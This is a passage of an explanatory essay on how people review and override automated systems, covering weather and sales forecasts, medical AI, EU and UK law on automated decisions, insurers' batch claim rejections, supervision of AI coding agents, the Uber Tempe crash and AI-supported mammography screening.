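In Pittsburgh, the forecasters rejected a model because they didn't believe it. In March 2017, forecasters in the northeastern United States seem to have set aside new model output partly because of how the public might react.

On Monday 13 March the National Weather Service predicted 18 to 24 inches of snow for New York City. Claims Journal's *Cautious National Weather Service Faces Criticism After Deciding to Keep Snow Forecast* (2017) reports that forecasters from Boston, New York, Philadelphia and Washington held a conference call that afternoon about models that now predicted much less snow. They decided to keep the forecast, and Central Park got 7.6 inches the next day.

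Mass compared the forecasts for New York's Kennedy airport in *The Nor'Easter of March 14* (2017). The snowfall measurements come from the Weather Prediction Center's review of the storm, *Northeast Winter Storm* (Novak, Carbin and colleagues, 2017).

| Forecast for Kennedy airport | Average or likeliest amount | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Weather service ensemble, Sunday | 12 inches | 1–29 inches |
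| Official forecast, Monday 4 a.m. | 17 inches | 8–22 inches |
| High-resolution research ensemble, started Monday 5 a.m. | 8 inches | 2–17 inches |
| Weather service ensemble, Monday 8 a.m. | 10 inches | (not given) |
| High-resolution single model, started Monday 5 p.m. | 10–11 inches | (one forecast) |
| Measured on Tuesday 14 March | 5.1 inches | |

Every model forecast in the table was too high, but the official forecast was the furthest off, and the snowfall was below its range. The boundary between rain and snow ran through the New York area, so a small shift in the storm's path made a large difference. Farther inland the storm was as bad as expected or worse, with more than two feet of snow in parts of Pennsylvania and upstate New York. The winds were close to the forecast. Mass considered the forecast a success in many ways, but thought the service should have backed away from its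 snow totals by Monday afternoon.

Greg Carbin, chief of forecast operations at the Weather Prediction Center, said the weather service had kept the higher amounts for this storm "out of extreme caution". He was concerned that a late cut would make people think the storm was no longer dangerous, when New York and Washington still faced ice and sleet. People often cite the storm as a case of forecasters putting consistency first, which is a little different from Carbin's explanation. The warning that swinging back and forth between forecasts harms the public came from Bob Henson, a meteorologist at a private company.

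A week later, Bob Thompson, the head of the service's Boston office, insisted in *After backlash, Boston’s National Weather Service defends nor’easter forecast* (2017) that forecasters never hold back information and always provide their latest and best thinking. His account and Carbin's could both be true if the forecasters doubted the new model runs. But Carbin's reasons were about how people would respond to a lower number, not how much snow would fall. If the forecasters kept the total for those reasons, it was probably no longer their best estimate.

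Hurricane specialists also avoid following every change in the models, but they issue a new forecast every six hours and can adjust it a little each time. By Monday afternoon the snowstorm was less than a day away, so there was hardly any time to adjust gradually. The service could have lowered its forecast snow total at once and kept a strong warning about ice, sleet and wind.

Mass argued that forecasters shouldn't second-guess their users, and a simple case supports him. Suppose a city adds half to any official snow forecast, to be safe. If forecasters have already raised their estimate from 10 inches to 17 for the same reason, the city will prepare for about 25 inches instead of 15. It can't correct for a safety margin it doesn't know about. Publishing the chance of each amount would let the city choose its own margin.

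### Company planners and sales forecasts

Company planners also tend to adjust forecasts upwards. Their software predicts how much of each product customers will buy, and the planners change the figure if they know about something the software leaves out, such as a coming promotion. For *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of the four, the planners' changes made the forecasts more accurate on average.

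The results varied widely around the average. Bigger changes tended to improve the forecast more, while small ones often made it worse. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

The size of a change probably matters because planners need a reason to make a big one. If the software expects sales of 1,000 and the planner knows that a promotion will add about 400, even a rough correction will help. A small change may reflect only a feeling that the figure looks low. If the software typically misses by 100 units and a planner moves each forecast up or down by 30 for reasons unrelated to demand, the typical error rises to about 104. The added error is small, but the company also pays for the planner's time. Weather forecasters' large changes to temperature forecasts also helped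 more than their small ones, though the small ones did help a little.

A change in the right direction can also make a forecast worse. It reduces the error only if it is less than twice the correction needed. If the software predicts sales of 1,000 and customers buy 1,100, raising the forecast by 150 cuts the error from 100 to 50, but raising it by 250 increases the error to 150. A planner who correctly expects a promotion to increase sales can therefore make the forecast worse by overestimating the increase.

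Optimism may not be the only reason for upward changes. A planner whose manager complains more about empty shelves than about unsold stock has a reason to raise the forecast, much as Carbin had a reason to keep the snow total high. Although the company may well want extra stock, it would do better to keep the sales forecast unbiased and decide separately how much extra to order. Otherwise, warehouse staff may add their own margin to the planner's.

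Some researchers think people shouldn't adjust computer forecasts at all. Stern quotes a 2001 review by Sanders and Ritzman, which called adjustment the least effective way to combine human judgement with a statistical forecast. They recommended that people give their own forecast and let a fixed rule combine the two. Stern's system for forecasting rain in Melbourne works like this. In one example, a statistical model gave a 62% chance of rain and the GFS weather model implied 100%. The system averaged these to get 81%, averaged that with its own forecast from the day before (65%) to get 73%, and then averaged that with the human forecaster's 47% to get 60%. Including the previous day's figure keeps the forecast from changing too sharply, and forecasters don't have to decide how much to moderate the change themselves.

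A fixed rule does badly when a person has decisive information at the last minute, as Sanders and Ritzman also recognised. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 1,400 because of a promotion, but the planner has just heard that the promotion is off and expects 1,000. Averaging the two gives 1,200, which is 200 too high, so the planner should replace the software's figure. The results from the four companies suggest a rough compromise, in which planners leave the forecast alone unless they can name a specific event that is missing from the software's data.

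### Doctors working without the AI they had got used to

The forecasters and planners always had the computer's forecast in front of them, so we can't tell from their records how well they would have done without it. A study of colonoscopy comes closer to showing this. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can analyse the video and point out possible growths.

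In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland. Reiss explains in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that the centres began to use AI routinely in late 2021, and that from then on examinations were done with or without it at random. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI before its introduction with those done without it afterwards.

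Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this fall of 6 points, or about a fifth. The true effect could be quite small or very large.

The random assignment means that doctors weren't saving the AI for difficult patients and doing the easy examinations without it. But the study had no similar centres that went without AI throughout, so anything else that changed during those months could have contributed to the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London cautions against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

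The patients may have changed. The odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones. But when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the fall was slightly larger. The odds of finding an adenoma after the AI's introduction were 0.69 times what they had been, compared with 0.73 times from the raw percentages. Differences that they didn't measure could still have contributed, as could a heavier workload.

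Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. The study ran only from September 2021 to March 2022, which is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose the ability to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have got used to relying on the AI to flag adenomas, and searched less actively when it was off. Budzyń and colleagues write of an effect on doctors' behaviour. The distinction matters because a doctor can probably change a habit faster than they can relearn a skill. A longer study could help tell the two apart by checking whether detection recovers after a few weeks without AI.

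Other evidence points the opposite way. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, considers the study a reassuring sign that doctors who use such systems can learn from them over the long term. This is plausible because a system that keeps pointing out growths a doctor has overlooked also shows the doctor what to look for. How people use an aid may affect whether they learn from it or come to depend on it. A doctor who searches first and then checks the AI's marks gets feedback on each examination, much as Kramar does when he compares his own analysis with the AI map.

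How much a 6-point fall in unaided detection matters to patients depends on how often doctors work without the AI. If a clinic uses the AI in half of its examinations, the AI has to raise detection in those by more than 6 points above the original rate before patients as a whole benefit. If the clinic uses it in 90%, a gain of 0.7 points is enough. This calculation counts the harm from lost skill only in examinations without the AI. A doctor who has stopped searching actively could also miss growths that the AI overlooks while it is switched on.

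## Human review in deployed decision systems: the law and the records

Forecasters and doctors check a computer's output mainly because this may improve the result. Banks, employers and welfare offices also have a legal reason. Some rules apply only to fully automated decisions, so an organisation may be able to avoid them by involving a person. Lawmakers and courts have therefore had to consider how much that person must do.

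### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

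The word "solely" leaves a gap, since a company can add an employee who approves whatever the computer proposes. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, closed part of this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment after a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

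The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when the score "plays a determining role" in whether someone gets credit. It relied on a German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain its method to the applicant, and the bank could not do so because it generally doesn't know the method. Such scoring is therefore prohibited unless one of the exceptions applies.

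The court's test is better than asking whether an employee pressed a button, because it depends on what happens to applicants in practice. But the court didn't say how often the result must follow the score for the score to be "determining". A high rate of refusals also doesn't show whether bank staff copied the score or read each file and agreed with it.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. These include many systems used for recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. The oversight must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.

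For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

Baum and Laux point out that many readers take Article 22 to require a person in the loop, whereas Article 14 requires someone who can correct the process from outside and is prepared to do so. A loan officer who has to approve every refusal might satisfy this common reading of Article 22 without providing the oversight that Article 14 requires.

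Article 14 covers two of the conditions for meaningful review, competence and authority, fairly well, but it doesn't mention time or motivation. A benefits office could train its staff about automation bias, give them an override button and assign each of them 400 cases a day. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to give overseers the "necessary support", which a court might take to include enough time. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for concentrating on the companies that provide AI systems, because this doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Awareness of the bias is also hard to enforce.

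As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. Under an amending law of July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender could therefore introduce a system in November 2027 and keep it outside the rule for years, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in the same package, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that these were still under negotiation after the AI Act amendments took effect.

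The UK has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so rubber-stamping doesn't count. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it lets a minister specify cases that do or don't qualify. Emma Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and replaced a general ban with permission subject to safeguards. The UK regulator opened a consultation on its guidance the following month.

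A token reviewer is less likely to satisfy the UK wording, but failing the test now has milder consequences. A company whose reviewers approve everything can often continue if it tells people about the automated decisions and lets them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Companies therefore have less reason to employ reviewers just for show, but many people will get a human review only if they know to ask for one.

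### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Governments in the US and elsewhere have adopted similar rules for their own algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, fourteen emphasised that officials could use their own discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

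Ben Green, who also ran the experiments with Chen on court risk scores, argues that most evidence suggests people can't do what these policies expect. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they were often harsher towards black defendants than towards white ones with the same score. Police in London trusted a facial recognition system too much, judging its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. Explanations of how an algorithm works are a popular remedy, but in some studies they made people trust wrong recommendations more.

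His second argument is that these policies make bad systems look acceptable. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence in that case because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use it if it isn't allowed to change any.

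Human oversight can also shift the blame for a system's errors onto the people who use it. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the companies that supplied the system more responsible.

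Green concludes that if officials don't trust an algorithm to work without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. Green overlooks systems that work well in most cases but go wrong in a few that a person can recognise. In a welfare office, for example, an important fact may come up only in conversation with a family. Officials can't always enter such facts into the algorithm, so having a reviewer may be the only practical way to consider them.

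Much of the evidence on harmful overrides also comes from experiments like Green and Chen's, in which people had hardly any information that the algorithm lacked. If an agency stops using an algorithm, officials go back to deciding alone, which Green acknowledges can be less accurate.

These objections weaken his general claim that oversight fails, but not his remedy. He wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that staff can oversee it, and to get approval from the public or an elected body. Agencies would test the oversight on ordinary people first, then on practitioners, and keep monitoring it in use. For decisions that need little discretion, he would let agencies rely mainly on a trustworthy algorithm, and he warns that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse. An agency that believes its staff have useful extra information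 should be able to demonstrate it. The main drawback is that the tests could delay a helpful system or make it too expensive for a small agency.

### Child-welfare staff who saw wrong scores

Some of the best evidence for human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect and decide which to investigate. Since 2016 a computer has given them a score based on the chance that a child will be removed from home within two years. For a time, a technical fault caused calculation errors in some of the data behind the scores, so staff saw the wrong score for some families.

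In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores that staff had seen with the ones they should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Green also mentions this study and accepts that staff were able to override many of the errors.

The fault amounted to an accidental version of Ghanem's test with planted errors, and it happened during real work without warning to the staff. They were also well placed to notice it because they had heard the caller's account, which the score did not include.

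However, the fault tested staff on only one kind of error. An experienced worker may well notice the mistake when a family with a long history of serious reports gets a low score. It is much harder to recognise a score that is calculated correctly but predicts the wrong outcome for a particular child. The study is good evidence that staff can catch faulty data, but weaker evidence that they can improve on a tool that works as intended.

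### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

At Cigna, a large US health insurer, doctors also had to approve a computer's output before it took effect. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that the company's software flagged claims in which the test or treatment didn't match the diagnoses Cigna would pay for. It passed these to company doctors, who signed the rejections in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

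That comes to about 100 hours for all the claims. The doctors could have reviewed some claims carefully within that average, but not many. Spending two minutes on each of just 1% of the claims would have taken all 100 hours, leaving no time for the rest.

Cigna answered that the software helped it pay doctors faster and that nobody was denied care, because the review took place after treatment. Patients could still be left with the bill. The short review times show that the doctors can't have assessed most of the claims, even though a doctor signed every rejection. The software may still have applied Cigna's payment rules correctly, so the rejections weren't necessarily wrong.

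### Why an override rate isn't enough

Regulators can't always find out how long a review took, so they may look instead at how often reviewers disagree with the computer. Green reports that European and British data protection authorities warn in their guidance that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the system too often. Companies that sell risk scores also point to overrides as a sign that staff are using their own judgement.

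But reviewers with the same override rate can get very different results. Suppose a computer makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, and two reviewers each override 50 decisions, a rate of 5%. The first corrects 40 errors and wrongly reverses 10 correct decisions, which reduces the number of errors from 50 to 20. The second corrects 10 errors and wrongly reverses 40 correct decisions, which increases the number to 80.

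A low override rate is just as hard to interpret, because even a perfect reviewer would rarely need to override an accurate computer. A regulator who treats a low rate as suspicious could push staff to override correct decisions. If the computer is wrong 1% of the time and staff override 5% of its decisions to avoid suspicion, at least four out of five overrides will be mistakes.

A more informative measure compares how often reviewers override outputs known to be wrong with how often they override outputs known to be right. If the two rates are about the same, the reviewers can't tell good outputs from bad ones, however many they override. De-Arteaga and colleagues could make this kind of comparison because they knew which scores the fault had affected. Most offices would have to plant errors or have a second person recheck a random sample of cases. Appeals are a poor substitute because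 people who appeal may differ from those who don't.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for banks to document how much their AI agents do alone. At one level, a person approves every important action and can see exactly what it will affect. A bank's claim to be at a given level fails if its approval logs show "reflexive acceptance". This is a sensible check, but the logs would also need to record how long people took, whether they opened the relevant material and what they did with actions they should have refused.

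### How people supervise AI agents

Anthropic has published some data of this kind on Claude Code, its AI agent that writes and runs software. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it edits a file or runs most commands. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of these requests. This figure has the same weakness as an override rate, because nobody knows how many of the requests users should have refused.

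An earlier Anthropic report, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (February 2026), is more useful because it compares users with different amounts of experience. New users used automatic approval for all the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.

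Many experienced users therefore seem to move from approving each action (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (being "on the loop"). Their higher interruption rate is some evidence that they are still watching. This shift may be a better use of their attention than clicking "yes" dozens of times an hour, and developers have begun to design agents that ask for fewer approvals.

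The rise in interruptions has other possible explanations. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, on which it goes wrong more often. People who distrusted the agent may have given up before their 750th session, which would make it look as if users had become more trusting. The data don't show how many bad actions either group missed.

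Programmers have a second chance to catch an agent's mistakes when a colleague reviews the finished code. They usually submit it as a *pull request*, a proposed change that others can comment on before it becomes part of the product. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations involved in AI. About 80% of pull requests without visible signs of AI use had at least one formal review by another person. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs, and it fell below 30% for accounts that ran fleets of agents.

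These gaps probably overstate the effect of AI. The 8.1-point difference disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may come from a few very active people. Fleet operators already had a review rate of only about 50% in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any AI-written changes, though the later fall to below 30% is still large. Approvals given without reading the code also count as reviews, so even the 80% is an upper limit on how much code received a meaningful review.

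### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. Engineers reached the target in the tenth month. By the end of the study period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

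| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21 | 44 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, because it also had more active developers, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Taken together, these figures imply that about nine times as many pull requests went without human review as before. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment as before. Some of those approvals may have followed careful reading, but reviewers with twice the workload probably did not read everything as closely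 as they used to.

When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the others. They also attracted about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to completion. The problem was the total volume of code, which affected AI-written and other code alike.

Despite this, the share of changes that developers later *reverted*, or undid, did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, because someone would have had to undo AI-written code that obviously didn't work.

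The revert rate doesn't count faults that nobody notices, and fewer people were now reading the code. For example, if 4% of changes are faulty and developers notice and undo half of them, the revert rate is 2%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 8% but developers notice and undo only a quarter, the revert rate is still 2%, while the share of faulty changes left in the product rises from 2% to 6%. Developers may also repair a faulty change instead of undoing it, and the study could link repairs to earlier changes only roughly.

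Reverts are also a poor measure of whether the code will be hard to maintain in two years or contains an undetected security flaw. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability. The company also had favourable conditions, with many new code repositories and no limit on spending for AI tools. The study couldn't establish whether the automated reviews caught what people no longer looked for. To find out, an employer could ask experienced programmers to closely check a random sample of changes that no person had reviewed, and compare the faults they find with those in a sample that people had reviewed.

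### The Uber test car in Tempe

People may have months to find a fault in software, but a person supervising a moving car has only seconds to react. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel, on the loop and in theory ready to take over.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before reacting, because false alarms might otherwise make it brake hard, and relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber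 had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to turn off while the test software was driving.

The operator had spent much of the trip looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television programme, and looked up about a second before the crash. The Board concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed. It gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about their complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. Managers could check video recordings of the operators, but rarely did.

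Watching television at the wheel is worse than the ordinary lapses of attention that psychologists measure, so the crash is weak evidence of how well a conscientious operator would have done. It is better evidence against Uber's safety plan, which relied on one person to stay alert for hours while the car usually needed no help. Bainbridge thought people could do this for only about half an hour. Uber could also have found out that an operator was using a phone by checking its own recordings.

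The legal consequences fit Green's complaint that blame falls on the person closest to the machine. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The Safety Board had put much of the responsibility on Uber, but it can only recommend changes.

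## Trials of giving people only part of the decisions

Uber's operator had to watch the road for the whole drive, although the car seldom needed help. *Selective review* requires less work from people because the machine decides the cases where its confidence is high, and a person decides only the rest. Whether this reduces errors depends mainly on how well the machine's confidence predicts its mistakes.

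### An example with 10,000 cases

Suppose a machine makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions. It makes 9,000 of them with high confidence and gets 1% of those wrong (90 errors). It makes the other 1,000 with low confidence and gets 20% wrong (200 errors). A human reviewer corrects 60% of the errors they see and wrongly overturns 2% of the correct decisions.

| Cases that a person reviews | Final errors, confident cases | Final errors, uncertain cases | Total |
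|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 200 | 290 |
| All 10,000 | 214 | 96 | 310 |
| Only the 1,000 uncertain cases | 90 | 96 | 186 |

Reviewing everything is worse than reviewing nothing, because among the confident cases the reviewer corrects 54 errors and introduces 178. By the review formula, this reviewer helps only where the machine is wrong more than about 3.2% of the time. The machine's error rate is below that threshold for the confident cases and above it for the uncertain ones, where the reviewer could overturn almost 15% of the correct outputs before review stopped helping.

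Selective review also leaves more time for each case. A team with 40 hours could spend about 14 seconds on each of 10,000 cases, or nearly two and a half minutes on each of 1,000. The extra time might help reviewers correct more than 60% of the errors. But cases that are hard for the machine are often hard for people too. If, among the uncertain cases, reviewers correct only 30% of the errors and overturn 5% of the correct outputs, 270 errors remain, not many fewer than with no review.

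### When the machine is confident and wrong

Even a perfect reviewer would miss the 90 errors among the confident cases, because nobody reviews those cases. Now suppose that the machine still makes 290 errors but its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, so that it is wrong 2.9% of the time in both groups. Reviewing the 1,000 "uncertain" cases then corrects 17 errors and introduces 19, raising the total to 292.

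Someone has to check a random sample of the confident cases carefully to find out how many errors remain among them, because the reviewers' own records would not show this. A sample of 500 would contain about 5 errors if the machine is wrong 1% of the time and about 15 if it is wrong 2.9% of the time, which is usually a large enough difference to tell the two rates apart.

Breast screening provides some evidence about mistakes that an AI makes confidently. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* examined the scores, from 1 (least suspicious) to 10 (most suspicious), that an AI system gave to past mammograms (breast X-rays), including those of 1,254 breast cancer cases. Twenty-six of the cancers had a score of 1. Screening had found only three of these, and the other 23 were *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between screenings. Radiologists reading the lowest-scoring scans had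 therefore caught few of the AI's worst misses. Some of those cancers may not have been visible to anyone. According to *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, only about 20–30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Lång and colleagues ran the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. In the Swedish programme, two radiologists normally read every scan, and the second can see the first's assessment. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard reading or reading with AI.

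In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots on scans that scored 8 or higher. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they saw the marks only after a first look without them. For the 1% of scans with the highest risk, they were told to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

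Designers usually try to prevent automation bias, but Lång and colleagues set out to use it. They expected radiologists who knew that a scan was low-risk to raise fewer false alarms, and radiologists who knew that it was high-risk to miss fewer cancers. An interim analysis of about 40,000 women in the AI group shows how unevenly the cancers were spread:

| AI score | Radiologists per scan | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
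|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The second radiologist's time therefore went to the 7% of women who had 85% of the cancers that screening found. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 61,248 readings with AI and 109,692 without for all the women in the trial, a reduction of 44%. Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without.

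The final results came in January 2026. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that screening with AI found 80.5% of the total of screen-detected and interval cancers, compared with 73.8% without AI. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome, because they tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening. Women screened with AI had 12% fewer of them (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76 without AI), but chance could explain the difference, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and the result only just meets that standard.

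These rates amount to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of 11, while screening with AI found 76 more cancers. Most of the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Finding them early may have helped the women, but some might have been caught in time at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. Of the 76, 53 were invasive, which makes the last possibility less likely. The other 23 had not spread into surrounding tissue, but about half of these were high-grade, and there was no increase in the lowest grade.

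The 44% figure is also an uncertain measure of the work saved, because Lång and colleagues didn't measure reading time. At their assumed rate of 50 scans an hour, the 36,886 readings saved by the time of the interim analysis would have taken about 740 hours. But *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* points out that a reading takes only 30 to 60 seconds and that radiologists have many other duties. It found that replacing one of the two readers with AI for every scan would have a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload at Norwegian breast centres.

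The Swedish trial tested whether software can choose which scans need a second radiologist. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial did not test what happens when the machine decides some cases alone. It had no group in which the AI made all the decisions, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. It also can't separate the effects of the marks, the scores and the change in the number of readers. The trial used one AI system and 16 radiologists, most of them experienced, at one centre.

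A further step would be to leave some scans unread, which *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* calls "rule-out". This is tempting because more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer. If nobody had read the scans that scored 1 to 7 in the interim analysis, radiologists would have avoided about two thirds of the remaining readings and missed six cancers. They would still have found 238 cancers, more than the 203 found in the group without AI.

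That calculation uses a cut-off chosen after the results were known, and the true loss could be larger than six. Radiologists who knew that a scan had a low score may have looked less carefully and missed cancers they would otherwise have found. About a quarter of the recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 were for symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. The software scored only the images, so a clinic that stopped reading low-scoring scans would need another way to act on the symptoms patients report.

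### Limits set in advance at The Weather Company

In selective review, people wait for the machine to pass them a case. At The Weather Company, the firm behind The Weather Channel's forecasts, forecasters instead choose the forecasts they are worried about and give the machine instructions before it produces them. The company adopted this "human over the loop" system in 2014 because editing by hand delayed forecasts by at least two hours. The new system left no time to check a forecast before publication. Rose, Eck and colleagues explain in *A Human Over the Loop Forecast Paradigm at The Weather Company (TWC)* that the company considered removing forecasters altogether, but kept them because its staff believed that people still improved forecasts for roughly the first 60 hours, especially for rain and unusual weather.

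The main tool is a *filter*, a rule that applies inside an area drawn on a map until a set time. In an example from a company document, a fictional forecaster thinks the automated forecast will be too cold near the Great Lakes overnight. He sets a filter that changes the published temperature to 32°F wherever the forecast is below 31°F and cloud covers at least 75% of the sky. The filter also applies to forecasts from later model runs.

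A rule like this saves a lot of editing, but it can block a correct update. Suppose a model run at ten in the evening correctly predicts that the sky will clear and the temperature will fall to 27°F. A plain minimum of 32°F would keep the frost out of the forecast. The cloud condition prevents this because the rule stops applying once the forecast sky is clear. The expiry time gives some protection against changes the forecaster didn't foresee.

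Senior forecasters can also change how much weight each model gets in the automatic blend. They can't see the combined result in advance, so the software first checks the new weights in a trial area. The forecaster then writes down the reasons for the change. Each weight affects a whole region, so a single judgement can improve or spoil thousands of forecasts.

Forecasters gave mixed reviews in a survey a year after the change. One said that preparing the forecast for a third of the country now took about 30 minutes instead of up to two hours. The same forecaster had found it hard to believe that their earlier edits were helping less than they had thought. The most common complaint was that forecasters couldn't see the forecast properly. They had no maps of hourly temperature or cloud, which one forecaster called "flying blind", and other maps could lag half an hour or more behind what customers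 were getting. To find mistakes, they had to click on one place after another. One worried that letting the models drive the forecast would lead to "meteorological cancer", the phrase Snellman had used in 1977.

Some forecasters also said that managers discouraged or even forbade corrections that made the maps look ragged, even when they greatly improved the forecast for a particular place. These forecasters could notice an error and had a tool to fix it, but were not always allowed to use it.

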